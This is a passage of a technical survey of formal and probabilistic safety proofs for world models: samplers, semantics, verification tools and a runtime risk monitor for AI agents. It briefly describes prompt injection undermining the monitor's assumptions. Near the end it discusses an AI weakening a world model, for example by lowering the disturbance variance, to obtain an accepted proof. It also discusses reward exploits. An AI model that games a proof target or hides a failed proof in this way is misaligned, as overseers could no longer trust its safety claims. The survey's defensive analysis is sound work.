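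Near the limit the possible values are also far apart. The two smallest values of u in the 32-bit version give 6.66 and 6.56, which for the robot's disturbance is a jump of 8 millimetres. An error of 10⁻⁷ metres per step is therefore out of reach for rare draws, and the prover has to choose a tolerance and pay for the draws that exceed it:

| Uniform draws | Largest disturbance | Error allowed per step | Probability of a larger error in 100 steps | Bound on simulated harm |
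|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.53 m | 1 mm | 0.3 in a million | 2.8 in a million |
| 53-bit | 0.69 m | 0.0001 mm | about 1 in a billion | 2.1 in a million |

The 32-bit row uses a margin of 5 millimetres, five times the error per step.

The missing tail hardly changes the robot's risk of leaving the lane, because a robot that leaves usually does so after several moderate outward pushes, the last of which is about 4.5 standard deviations, well inside either limit. The tail matters more if the harm is the load falling off whenever a single disturbance exceeds 0.56 metres, or 7 standard deviations. Over 100 steps, this has a probability of about 2.6 in 10 billion in the model but exactly zero in the simulator with 32-bit uniforms, however many runs the engineers make.

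The random generator's seed also limits the simulator, which can produce at most 4.3 billion different runs from a 32-bit seed. The direct calculation put the robot's risk at no more than 6 in 10^12, so on average at most 0.03 of those runs would end in harm, and most likely none would.

### Arithmetic that defeats a proof

Floating-point errors can also undermine a formal proof that assumes the program computes with real numbers. Over the real numbers, a program that adds 100 million to x and then subtracts 100 million provably returns x. In 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, the same program returns 0 for every x between −4 and 4.

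In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used floating-point error to efficiently find inputs on which a network violated a robustness property that a verifier had certified. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier in the study. Some of those verifiers correctly bounded the exact result, but the deployed network computes a rounded one.

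### Physics engines

The Scenic program relies on a simulator, often a game engine, to determine how a car moves when it brakes. A game engine advances the world in time steps, and the step size is part of the model even if it is undocumented.

Suppose an engineer halves the robot's time step for a smoother picture. Each half-step corrects 10% of the distance from the centre, which is nearly equivalent to 20% per full step. But if the engineer forgets to shrink the disturbance's standard deviation from 0.08 for the half-steps, the standard deviation of the robot's position rises from 0.13 to 0.18 metres. The union bound on harm rises from 6 in 10^12 to about 10 in a million. The certificate's one-step inequality fails for the new code, so rechecking it would catch the mistake.

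Some engines tie the time step to how fast the computer can draw each frame, so the load on the machine can change the simulation's results. Parallel threads add more variation because they can change the order of floating-point additions, which affects the sum. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. In *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated identical tests in CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They found that its results were not precise enough in general, but that variation between runs became negligible under some hardware and software settings.

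A modeller can treat the variation caused by the engine's timing as a choice without a probability. If it never moves the robot by more than 5 centimetres in a step, the earlier proof for a pushed robot covers it, with a bound of 1.55 in 10,000. That 5-centimetre limit would need evidence.

### Samplers with proofs

*Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, 2022) describes Zar, a compiler that turns a probabilistic program into a sampler that uses only fair coin flips. To return "true" with probability 2/3, for example, the sampler flips a coin and returns "true" on heads. On tails it flips again, returning "false" on tails and starting over on heads. The programs may contain unbounded loops and yes-or-no observations, but they must be discrete, use rational probabilities and halt with probability 1.

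Zar's main theorem, checked in the proof assistant Coq, states that if the streams of random bits are uniformly distributed, the share of samples with any given property converges to that property's probability under the program's semantics. The theorem doesn't bound how many bits a sample needs. A simulated race between a hare and a tortoise used 194 bits per sample on average, but 1,377 when the program conditioned on the race lasting at least 20 steps, because the sampler discards every shorter race.

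No sequence of streams can meet the theorem's assumption as printed. Let U be any countable union of sets of the form "all streams that begin with this string". The assumption requires the share of streams that fall in U to converge to the probability of U, for every such U. But for any sequence, we can choose U to be the set of all streams that match stream 0 in the first two bits, or stream 1 in the first three, and so on. Every stream in the sequence is in U, so the share is 1, but U has probability at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2.

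Allowing only unions that a computer can list repairs the definition, because almost every sequence then qualifies. For one program and one condition, the law of large numbers already gives convergence with probability 1 when the bits are fair and independent. But the error shows that someone still has to check that a proof's assumptions can hold, because a proof assistant checks only whether the conclusion follows from them.

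SampCert, by de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, contains samplers for discrete versions of the Laplace and normal distributions. Their theorem, checked in Lean, gives the exact probability of every integer that each sampler can return. Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its privacy products. One way of running them requires trusting only 57 additional lines of C++, including the line that reads random bytes from the operating system. The deployed version is instead translated from Lean to the language Dafny and then to Python, so Amazon also trusts those translators. The verified code was more than twice as fast as an existing implementation of the same algorithm.

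SampCert's proof has a consequence for the robot. Let the disturbance be a whole number k of micrometres, with probability proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²) and σ = 80,000. Line 1 of the certificate needs the average of exp(s(m + w)²), and for this discrete disturbance the average is never greater than for the normal one:

1. For a standard normal Z, exp(su²) is the average of exp(√(2s) Z u). It is therefore enough to compare the averages of exp(λw) for each number λ.
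2. For the normal disturbance that average is exp(λ²σ²/2). For the discrete one it is the same number times a ratio of two sums over the grid, with a shifted bell curve on top and a centred one below.
3. The ratio is at most 1. De Medeiros and colleagues proved this in Lean as a step towards their privacy theorem.

The bound of 2.1 in a million thus holds for the discrete robot without any error term. The simulator can avoid rounding entirely if it also computes the steering with exact fractions, which is practical because 0.8 is 4/5 and the fractions after 100 steps involve whole numbers of only about 250 bits.

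Exact samplers also exist for continuous distributions. The samplers in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* store a draw as an unfinished list of binary digits and flip another coin whenever a calculation needs one more digit. This avoids rounding and cut-off tails. The proofs assume two standard facts about integrals as axioms and don't show that the samplers halt.

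*Iris in Lean* closes that gap for the normal distribution with a proof that the sampler is correct and halts with probability 1. A system of language-model agents translated the underlying logic into Lean within a few days, and the researchers then extended it to continuous distributions. They also proved four bounds on the sampler's tail probabilities. A robot at 0.9 metres would have to move 3.5 standard deviations to leave the lane. At that distance, the bounds range from 0.23, which is too loose to be useful, to 0.0005, and the true two-sided probability is 0.00047.

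### Replacing real numbers with intervals

If a program only compares its real numbers with constants, it needs to know only which interval between those constants each number falls in. *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs* (Wu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds SLICE on this observation. For example, a program might draw x from a standard normal distribution, then test whether x is below 0.1 if it is below 0.8, and whether it is below 2 otherwise. SLICE replaces the draw with a choice among four intervals (below 0.1, 0.1 to 0.8, 0.8 to 2, and 2 or above), with probabilities 0.5398, 0.2483, 0.1891 and 0.0228.

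The thresholds may be far from the draw, behind function calls, lists or recursion, so SLICE finds them by type inference. Each real number's type records every constant that the program compares it with. Wu and colleagues prove that the discrete program gives a yes-or-no query the same probability as the original, and existing tools can then calculate that probability. One example program draws points for a random number of rounds, and SLICE with a model checker found that the points hit all four of the program's random intervals with probability 0.0345.

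The restrictions are severe for physical models. SLICE allows no arithmetic on real numbers and no comparison of two unknown ones, so it can't handle the robot's update, 0.8x + w. The theorem also doesn't cover conditioning on an exact reading of a continuous quantity, so a user has to replace the reading with a narrow interval. A safety proof must also keep track of how the tool rounds the interval probabilities. In one printed example they add up to 0.999999, so a proof that used them unchanged would have to count the missing 0.000001 as probability of harm.

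### Verified compilation

Most modelling languages compile a program into a density for an inference algorithm to explore, rather than drawing samples directly from the program. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2017) verifies such a compiler for a small functional language, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The paper proves that the compiler's output is a density of the distribution that the source program denotes.

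*Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2018) covers a full-sized language but proves less. It translates Stan programs into languages that draw samples, and shows that the original and translated programs have the same unnormalised measure up to a constant factor. The constant cancels, like the doubled weights in density addition, so P(harm) is unchanged.

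*Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, by Tassarotti and Tristan, presents ProbCompCert, a compiler for part of Stan, with Coq proofs for several of its key passes. The aim is a guarantee that extends to the assembly code. The compiler's documentation describes it as a prototype with parts under verification. Even a finished version would not prove that the inference algorithm has explored the density properly.

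### Approximate inference

A proof that bounds the harmful weight from above and the total weight from below gives an upper bound on the exact posterior probability of harm. The proof doesn't depend on an inference algorithm, and it doesn't imply that an estimate from a finite sample is accurate.

An estimate of the probability of a rare harm can be badly wrong even when the posterior draws are exact. Suppose the posterior gives the robot's disturbance a standard deviation of 0.08 metres with probability 0.99 and 0.12 metres with probability 0.01. The probability of harm is about 5 in 10 million, nearly all of it from the second case. With 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the second case, and the estimate is then at most 6 in 10^12.

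In practice, the draws rarely follow the posterior exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most common method, produces a chain of dependent draws whose distribution approaches the posterior. If the chain's distribution is within total variation distance d of the posterior, every event's probability is off by at most d, so d must be below one in a million to prove a limit of one in a million. Engineers seldom have such a bound, and Bagnall and colleagues note that a chain can appear to have converged when it has not. If a posterior has two separate regions and a chain crosses between them once in a million steps on average, the chain has a 99% chance of staying in the region where it started for 10,000 steps. Four such chains started from the same place would all stay in that region 96% of the time, and their agreement would look like convergence.

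Papp (2025) offers a partial remedy, a family of test distributions for checking implementations of these algorithms. Their densities have exact formulas, and other methods can sample them very precisely, so developers have a reliable answer to compare with. A proof can also be used to check an implementation. If it bounds P(harm) at 2.1 in a million and one of a thousand simulated runs ends in harm, then either an event with probability at most 0.0021 occurred or the simulator doesn't match the model.

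Inference error matters most when the deployed system acts on the estimate. If the robot infers its position from sensor data and steers by the result, the inference algorithm is part of the policy, and a proof that assumes the exact posterior does not cover the deployed robot. In the pushed-robot example, steering corrects 20% of the estimated distance, so an estimate off by at most 0.25 metres misplaces the robot by at most 0.05 metres per step. The bound is again 1.55 in 10,000, plus the probability that the estimate is ever off by more than 0.25 metres.

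### Three policies

A developer could try to verify the whole chain. This is nearly possible for the warehouse robot, using a verified discrete sampler and exact fractions, though the developer would still have to trust the compiler, the processor and the source of random bits. It is much harder for a traffic simulator, because the verified tools above cover samplers, discrete programs and parts of one compiler, but not physics engines. Verification seems most worthwhile for small components that many models share. Samplers are the clearest case because their faults are hard to see and their proofs can be reused.

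Another policy is to prove the safety property of the floating-point program itself. The prover can treat each rounding error as a push that an adversary chooses. For the robot, a push of 10⁻⁷ metres leaves the bound at 2.1 in a million, provided that the average of B under the sampler, a finite sum over its possible outputs, is no larger than the average under the normal distribution. The result applies directly to the code, without a coupling to a continuous model, but it can become false if the compiler settings, the processor or a library changes. With a generous allowance, such as a micrometre per step, the proof would remain valid after most of these changes, and the robot's bound would barely change.

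The policy that takes the least work is to measure the discrepancy by testing. Testing works on any engine and finds the faults that Dutta and colleagues and Jarma and colleagues describe. *ProbTest* (2025) shows that it can also give explicit guarantees. The tool calculates how many times to repeat a test to find a bug with a chosen probability. With a target of 95%, it found each of eight bugs planted in a randomised data structure in at least 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

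Testing can't measure small discrepancies. Bagnall and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from their verified 10,000-sided die and measured a total variation distance of 0.124 from the uniform distribution. The sampler was correct, and chance alone produces a distance of that size with so few samples per face. Errors that matter at one in a million are far smaller, so testing would miss them unless the engineers know which event to look for and can run the simulator millions of times.

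For systems that damp their own errors, as the robot does, the best combination is probably a proof with a margin that covers rounding, a verified sampler if the tails matter, and ordinary tests for everything else. In systems with collisions or unstable motion, small errors can grow until they change the outcome, and there may be no margin that covers them. Testing is then the main evidence about the simulator, and any safety figure that depends on simulated runs should be reported with the test's confidence level.

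## How far existing semantics and tools meet these needs

The warehouse robot's proof needed only ordinary kernels on the real line. Some world models also learn from data, run for an unlimited time, draw whole functions at random or leave some choices without probabilities. Researchers have built several families of semantics for these features, but none handles all of them well, so the right one depends on the model.

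### Five families of semantics

| Family | What a program denotes | Scoring | Loops with no fixed limit | Random functions | Choices without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels on standard Borel spaces | A probability distribution over results for each input | If the total weight stays bounded | Yes, endless runs become missing weight | No | Yes, as convex sets of distributions |
| s-finite kernels | A countable sum of bounded kernels, whose total weight may be infinite | Yes | Yes | No | Need a separate construction |
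| Quasi-Borel spaces | A way of drawing results, where two ways with the same distribution count as equal | Yes | Full recursion needs extra structure | Yes, but "somewhere" may not be an event | Need a separate construction |
| Domain-based models | The limit of what the program has produced after more and more steps | In some versions | Yes | Yes, but hard to combine with continuous draws | Yes, as convex sets |
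| Probability sheaves | A random variable on a source of randomness that grows with each draw | No | No | Yes | No |

Kernels on standard Borel spaces are enough for any model whose state is a list of numbers, whose runs have a time limit, and whose scores are bounded. That covers the robot and probably most models engineers would write for a first safety proof.

The s-finite family matters once the total weight can be infinite, because the order of two unrelated lines can then change the answer. Suppose one line draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, another lets y range over all real numbers with weight 1 on every point, and the program keeps only the runs in which x = y. Summing over y first gives 1 for each x, since exactly one y matches, and averaging over x then gives a total weight of 1. If we average over x first, we get 0 for each y, since the matching x has probability zero, and the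 total is 0. The weighting of y is not s-finite. For s-finite kernels the two orders always agree, so a prover can reorder unrelated lines without checking anything else.

Domain-based models go back to Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin's work of 1989. They treat a recursive program as the limit of its unrollings, which suits loops and recursion but makes it hard to support continuous draws and function types together. In 2019 Matthijs Vákár, Ohad Kammar and Sam Staton added a domain-style order to quasi-Borel spaces. The result supports functions, scoring and recursion. It is probably the best choice for a very general modelling language, although the event "the load exceeds the limit somewhere" is still a problem when the load is a random function.

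Probability sheaves, the last family, come from Alex Simpson's 2017 work. Ho, Wu and Raad (2026), in *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, use them to interpret a program as a random variable, much as a statistician would. Each uniform draw extends the source of randomness by a new, independent dimension and returns the value along it. The main gain is a logic in which a prover can write "x is independent of y" as an ordinary statement about programs that use functions and continuous draws. The paper uses this logic to prove that the Box–Muller method for normal draws gives independent outputs when its inputs are independent. It also proves that the outputs depend on each other when the same draw is fed in twice, which is an easy mistake to make in a simulator's code.

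In this semantics, a program can drop any computation whose result it doesn't use. This law holds for coin tosses, but it fails for loops that may never end and for scoring, since a line that doubles a run's weight matters even if no later line uses its result. The semantics therefore doesn't cover learning from data, and adding learning would mean giving up a law that helps make reasoning easy.

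All five families describe exact real numbers, so none of them replaces the separate argument about rounding.

### Measure theory in Lean and Isabelle

A proof assistant can check a safety proof only if someone has formalised the mathematics the proof uses. Lean's library Mathlib has nearly 2.5 million lines, according to de Medeiros and colleagues. It contains sigma-algebras, the Lebesgue integral, product measures, kernels, conditional expectation, and martingales with a theorem about stopping them early. Together with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem that Marion formalised, this covers the general theory behind the robot's five lines. The normal integral in line 1 and the stopping argument in line 5 are standard applications of that theory.

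Isabelle has had a comparable library for longer. It includes measure theory, kernels, Markov chains and the central limit theorem, and Eberl and colleagues built their verified density compiler on it. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs also contains quasi-Borel spaces and s-finite measures. Work on continuous time is more recent in Lean, where Degenne, Marion and others have constructed Brownian motion in a project built on Mathlib.

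The kind of integral a program logic uses affects what it can prove. The earlier logic for exact samplers, by de Medeiros, Liu and colleagues, uses the Riemann integral, which is simpler to formalise. It cannot prove that a uniform draw is never a rational number, because the function that is 1 on the rationals and 0 elsewhere has no Riemann integral. The newer logic in *Iris in Lean* uses Mathlib's Lebesgue integral, so this fact follows from a library theorem that every countable set of real numbers has length zero.

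The newer logic was converted from an existing one in a way that saved work. Its set of program expressions has a sigma-algebra that depends on the one chosen for the real numbers. If every set of reals counts as an event, the result is the old logic for discrete programs, so all the old proofs still hold. Removing that assumption one lemma at a time then extended the proofs to the usual Borel sets. The four tail bounds for the normal sampler took under 300 lines, because Mathlib supplied most of the mathematics.

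### Tools that compute bounds

#### Working backwards from the result

*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz et al., 2026) presents a verifier for discrete probabilistic programs. The user names a quantity at the end of the program, such as 1 if harm has occurred and 0 otherwise. The verifier works backwards through the code to find the expected value of that quantity as a function of the starting state. For example, if the last line adds 1 to x with probability 1/2, the expected final value of x is its value before that line plus 0.5.

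A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a formula that bounds the expected final value from any state in the loop. Caesar checks that one more pass cannot raise the formula's expected value, which is the same kind of one-step inequality that the robot's certificate satisfies. Caesar passes the inequality to Z3, a program that searches for a counterexample and can often prove that none exists.

Caesar meets several of these needs. It allows choices that have no assigned probabilities, and an equivalence theorem connects its backwards calculation to a step-by-step game semantics. It also warns about unsound combinations of proof rules. For example, checking only the first ten passes of a loop can refute an upper bound on harm but cannot prove one, because harm may happen on a later pass.

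In one example, a sender retries lost packets, and each try fails with probability 0.01. The claimed bound is a formula in the number of packets and tries, which comes to about 1 in 10,000 for 100 packets with three tries each. Such bounds can be very small because the tool works with formulas rather than samples.

Continuous draws are harder because each one introduces an integral. Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, replace the integral over a uniform draw with a sum. They divide the range into N equal cells and, for an upper bound, use the quantity's largest value in each cell. In Caesar this becomes a fair choice among the N cells, followed by an adversary's choice of a point in the chosen cell. Drawing from N evenly spaced points instead would be simpler but could give a result that is too high or too low.

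The running example estimates π by drawing points in a unit square and counting those in a quarter circle, which has area 0.785. The bound per point falls from 1.000 with N = 2 to 0.875 with N = 8 and 0.837 with N = 16. With N = 32, the verifier gave no answer within its three-minute limit.

Cells of equal size give loose bounds on the probability of rare harm. If harm happens when a uniform draw exceeds 0.999999, its probability is one in a million, but the sum counts the whole last cell as harmful. With 16 cells the bound is 1/16, and a bound of two in a million would need half a million cells. Batz and colleagues mention cells of varying size, which would help here, as future work.

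Conditioning can also make the bound useless. One of the paper's programs adds up M uniform draws and conditions each on being at most 0.5, so the expected sum is M/4. The paper's bound is 0.1875 × M × 2^M. For ten draws this is 1,920, although the sum cannot exceed 5. The bound is so large because the total weight in the denominator halves with every draw, while the bound on the numerator doesn't shrink with it.

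#### Running the program on boxes

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, bound a posterior from both sides. Every run of a program uses a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each draw. Their tool, GuBPI, cuts these ranges into intervals and runs the program on whole boxes of lists at once. For each box it finds a lowest and highest result and a lowest and highest weight:

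1. For a lower bound on an event's weight, it takes the boxes that certainly end in the event and adds up volume times lowest weight.
2. For an upper bound, it takes the boxes that might end in the event and adds up volume times highest weight.
3. It bounds the total weight in the same way and divides.

When recursion goes too deep, GuBPI bounds everything that could follow instead of cutting the recursion off. Beutner and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the bounds computed from boxes converge to the true posterior as the boxes shrink.

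In the hardest recursive example from Beutner and colleagues, a lost pedestrian starts up to 3 kilometres from home and takes random steps until reaching it. A step counter then reads 1.1 kilometres, and the task is to infer where the walk began. Two standard inference algorithms gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that ruled out one of the answers. A statistical check of the algorithm that produced it ran for 32 hours without a conclusion, and they estimated that a proper check would take more than 300 hours.

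GuBPI also exposed errors in an earlier program analyser that was supposed to give guarantees. The two tools' bounds contradicted each other on some benchmarks, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. A claimed guarantee can therefore be wrong if nobody has verified the code that computes it.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of draws. A one-dimensional mixture model took 39 seconds, and its two-dimensional version took 4 hours. For the robot, cutting each of the 100 disturbances into just two intervals would give 2^100 boxes, about 1.3 × 10^30. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) continues this line of work for discrete programs.

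#### Properties of endless runs

Certificates are the only one of these methods that doesn't need more computation for longer runs. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang's *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) automates the search for polynomial certificates that a program satisfies a temporal specification with probability 1. Relaxing the rule that a certificate may never be negative raised the success rate on 170 programs by 20 to 23.5 percentage points. These certificates are useful for showing that a loop ends, but they give no bound for a property that holds with probability 0.999.

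Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, compute numerical bounds for such specifications, including after conditioning on observations. Their tool, TPInfer, uses numerical optimisation to search for polynomials. On five small programs it took between 17 minutes and 8 hours per property. The intervals are wide, and for one event with probability 0.5 the bounds were 0.50 and 0.75.

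TPInfer has two weaknesses as a basis for safety proofs. First, it multiplies a bound for "visits the bad states only finitely often" by a bound for "returns to the good states forever". If one coin toss at the start decides both, they occur together with probability 1/2, but the product of their probabilities is 1/4. The theorem behind the multiplication assumes that every run does both, so it does not justify the product for programs where only some runs do. The bounds may still be right, since simulated probabilities fell inside every interval in the main results. Second, a further test gave a lower bound of 0.508 when simulation gave 0.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to rounding in the solver. Checking the polynomials in exact arithmetic afterwards would remove that problem.

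Polynomial certificates also give loose bounds on the probability of rare events. For the robot, the certificate x² rises by at most 0.0064 per step and bounds the probability of harm by 0.64. The certificate x⁴ lowers that bound to 0.038, and the exponential certificate lowers it to 2.1 in a million.

#### A program logic with ordinary measure theory

Continuous Total Eris, a logic that de Medeiros and colleagues built in Lean, covers programs that combine continuous draws, functions and mutable memory. It uses the same error credits as the older logic for exact samplers, but it counts a run that never ends as a failure, so a bound on the failure probability also covers those runs.

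The largest proof so far concerns the exact normal sampler. People still write such proofs by hand, with help from Lean's tactics, so there is no running time to compare. The logic applies to programs that draw random values, so a world model that scores runs against data would need rewriting, for example as a loop that redraws until the simulated data match.

#### Monitoring an AI agent

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents the remaining tool, which bounds the risk of an agent's next action just before it happens instead of analysing a program in advance. A policy in Datalog, a language of if-then rules, describes how sensitive data spread as the agent copies, merges and edits files. Classifiers and past failure rates supply probabilities for the basic facts.

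In their example, file a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on a, which fails with probability 0.1, merges the result with b and sends it to an outsider. If the three facts are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.272. Without that assumption it can be as high as 0.3, which happens if redaction fails only when a is sensitive and b is not.

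Computing the exact worst case requires a distribution over all combinations of facts, which double in number with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probabilities of single facts and pairs. This gives a much smaller optimisation problem whose solution is never below the true worst case. The method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on two sets of agent runs and 1.9 seconds on a set of security analyses.

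In the tests, the method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The theorem guarantees this, so the more informative result is that the method almost never blocked any other action. On shell commands with a limit of 0.5, a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 70% of the actions it should have. These results come from runs with randomly generated classifier probabilities and at most 12 facts and rules, the largest number for which computing the exact answer was practical.

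A bound that holds under every possible correlation becomes loose over long runs. If an agent merges 100 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.01, the worst-case probability that the result contains sensitive data is 1, since the sensitive cases might never overlap. If the files are independent, the probability is 0.63. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this drift towards 1 the method's main limitation.

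#### How the tools compare

| Tool | Programs it accepts | Guarantee | Hardest example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar with cells | Coin flips, uniform draws and loops with invariants from the user | Upper bound on an expected value, or lower bound with a different treatment of endless runs | Quarter circle, race between a tortoise and a hare | All case studies within 12 seconds |
| GuBPI | Continuous draws, scoring, functions and recursion | Lower and upper bounds on the posterior | Lost pedestrian, two-dimensional mixture | 84 minutes, 4 hours |
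| TPInfer | Loops with polynomial updates | Bounds on temporal properties, with the doubt about products | Five small programs | 17 minutes to 8 hours per property |
| Continuous Total Eris | Continuous draws, functions and memory | Upper bound on failure, including endless runs | Exact normal sampler | People write the proof |
| Agent monitor | One run of an agent, with a policy in Datalog | Upper bound under any correlation | Security analyses with up to eight queries | 0.2 to 1.9 seconds on average |

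None of the three automatic program analysers can currently prove the robot's bound of 2.1 in a million. Caesar with cells does not support draws from a normal distribution, GuBPI would need too many boxes, and TPInfer's polynomials are too weak. Specialised certificate searches for control systems, such as the one by Steinhardt and Tedrake, suit the robot much better, but they accept equations of motion, not general programs. The best way to get a small bound for a physical system today is to find the certificate with such a search and then check it in a proof assistant.

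### What holds safety proofs back

#### The case that automation lags

Convergence theorems by Beutner and colleagues and by Batz and colleagues show that arbitrarily tight bounds exist for wide classes of programs. This supports the view that the semantics is good enough and the tools are slow. In practice, the tools fail because of the number of boxes, the size of the formulas and the search for invariants, and a better semantics would not change any of these.

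This view seems right for models that sample, score and loop over numbers. Mathlib and Isabelle already contain the theory, and the hard part is finding a certificate for a system with dozens of interacting variables. Kaminski and Katoen showed that no proof format covers every true upper bound, which could limit even better search, but engineers can choose models that avoid the worst cases.

#### The case that the full semantics does not exist yet

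ARIA takes a more demanding view. In its April 2024 call, it asked for languages that give bounds for a whole class of models at once, combine models in three ways and keep proofs intact after small edits. As of May 2026, the reference definition of such languages had been promised but not delivered. ARIA probably would not fund this work if it thought an existing semantics was enough.

Existing methods meet some of these needs individually, but they don't automatically work together. For example, it can be hard to combine learning from data with unknown choices. Suppose we know only that the probability of a pallet in the lane is between 0.1 and 0.5. The camera reports a pallet, with likelihood 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if not. A prior of 0.1 gives a posterior of 0.5, and a prior of 0.5 gives 0.9, so the worst-case posterior is 0.9. A tool that bounds the harmful weight and the total weight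 separately divides the largest harmful weight, 0.45, by the smallest total weight, 0.18. The result is 2.5, which is useless as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

The remedy is to keep both weights paired for each way of making the choice and to divide only at the end. This is trivial for two candidate priors. When choices over real numbers are made at every step of a loop, each part of the semantics has to preserve the pairing. Liell-Cock and Staton's language of named unknowns covers only finitely many outcomes and no unbounded loops, so much of this work remains to be done.

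A common definition would also help teams work together, because those that model the brakes, the sensors and the traffic need to mean the same thing by a choice or an interface. But a single team with one application has no reason to wait for a common definition. It can use an existing family that has the features its model needs.

#### The case that models and specifications are the bottleneck

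Even if every theorem so far is correct, the proofs may not make anyone safer, because the probability of harm may depend mostly on what the model leaves out. In the robot example, an unmodelled forklift that knocks the robot off course once in a million steps adds about 50 times the proven bound to the probability of harm, and no improvement in semantics or automation would reveal the forklift.

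The papers that present these tools report the same difficulty. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to decide by hand what some shell commands do to sensitive data, because commands that launch other commands have no fixed effect. They note that real agents write and run arbitrary scripts, which nobody can model in advance. Their guarantee also assumes that an attacker cannot influence how often the classifiers and redaction tools fail, but an attacker may be able to do so through prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over an agent. Similarly, the simulated sensors on ScenicProver's car seemed to violate the limits in their data sheets.

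Dalrymple and colleagues rightly reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, but doing so can weaken the safety guarantee. A model error of one in a thousand per step allows the robot's failure probability to reach 0.095 over 100 steps, and the agent monitor's bound reaches 1 when many facts are left unconstrained.

For physical systems that operate among people, this seems to be the strongest of the three cases. Semantics still makes a difference there, because engineers can test the predictions of a program with a clear meaning step by step, while a model that nobody can interpret gives them much less to check. In closed settings, such as a sampler, a communication protocol or a fixed set of file operations, people can write down nearly everything that matters. Automation and semantics are therefore the main limits, and safety proofs are likely to succeed there first.

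### Whether AI-written proofs change the cost

Writing proofs has traditionally been the most labor-intensive part of formal verification. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The quick work of AI systems on ScenicProver's drone, and on moving a probabilistic logic into Lean, also suggests that AI can reduce this labor.

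These results suggest that writing a proof will soon take little effort once someone has stated a true theorem. The effect should be largest where a tool needs an invariant from the user, as Caesar does. A language model can propose hundreds of formulas, and the checker rejects the bad ones, so a wrong guess wastes only computing time. The same holds for certificates like the robot's, where finding B was the creative step and checking it took five lines.

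But the properties that Claude proved for the libraries differ from a bound on harm. One of them is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, on any input up to a set size:

- It contains no probability. The claim covers every input, so a proof needs no distribution over inputs, and no one has to defend one.
- The object of the proof is the code itself. Someone must trust a description of how the chip and the programming language behave, but the same description serves for every library. A safety proof needs a new world model for each warehouse or road.
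- "No memory errors" means nearly the same thing for every library. What counts as harm, and how much risk to accept, differs from one application to the next.
- If the proof fails because of a bug, the prover can repair the code. Claude did this for some of the libraries before proving them correct.

The last difference is the most important for safety. Changing a program until a proof succeeds is good engineering when the program is the product, but when the program is a world model, doing so produces a model of a safer world than the real one. If an AI could edit the robot's model, the easiest way for it to get a proof would be to lower the standard deviation of the disturbances, and Lean would accept the resulting proof. Language models have found exploits when their reward was the likelihood, which shows that this concern is realistic.

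A sensible division of work would let AI systems write proofs, search for certificates and translate between languages, while people approve the model, the harm event and the limit ε before any search begins. The people who approve these should also lock them, so that an AI whose proof fails must report the failure and cannot change the theorem. AI systems can also help with the models, for example by looking for events that a model leaves out and comparing its predictions with logs. That work has no checker as reliable as Lean, so it will probably get easier more slowly than writing proofs will.
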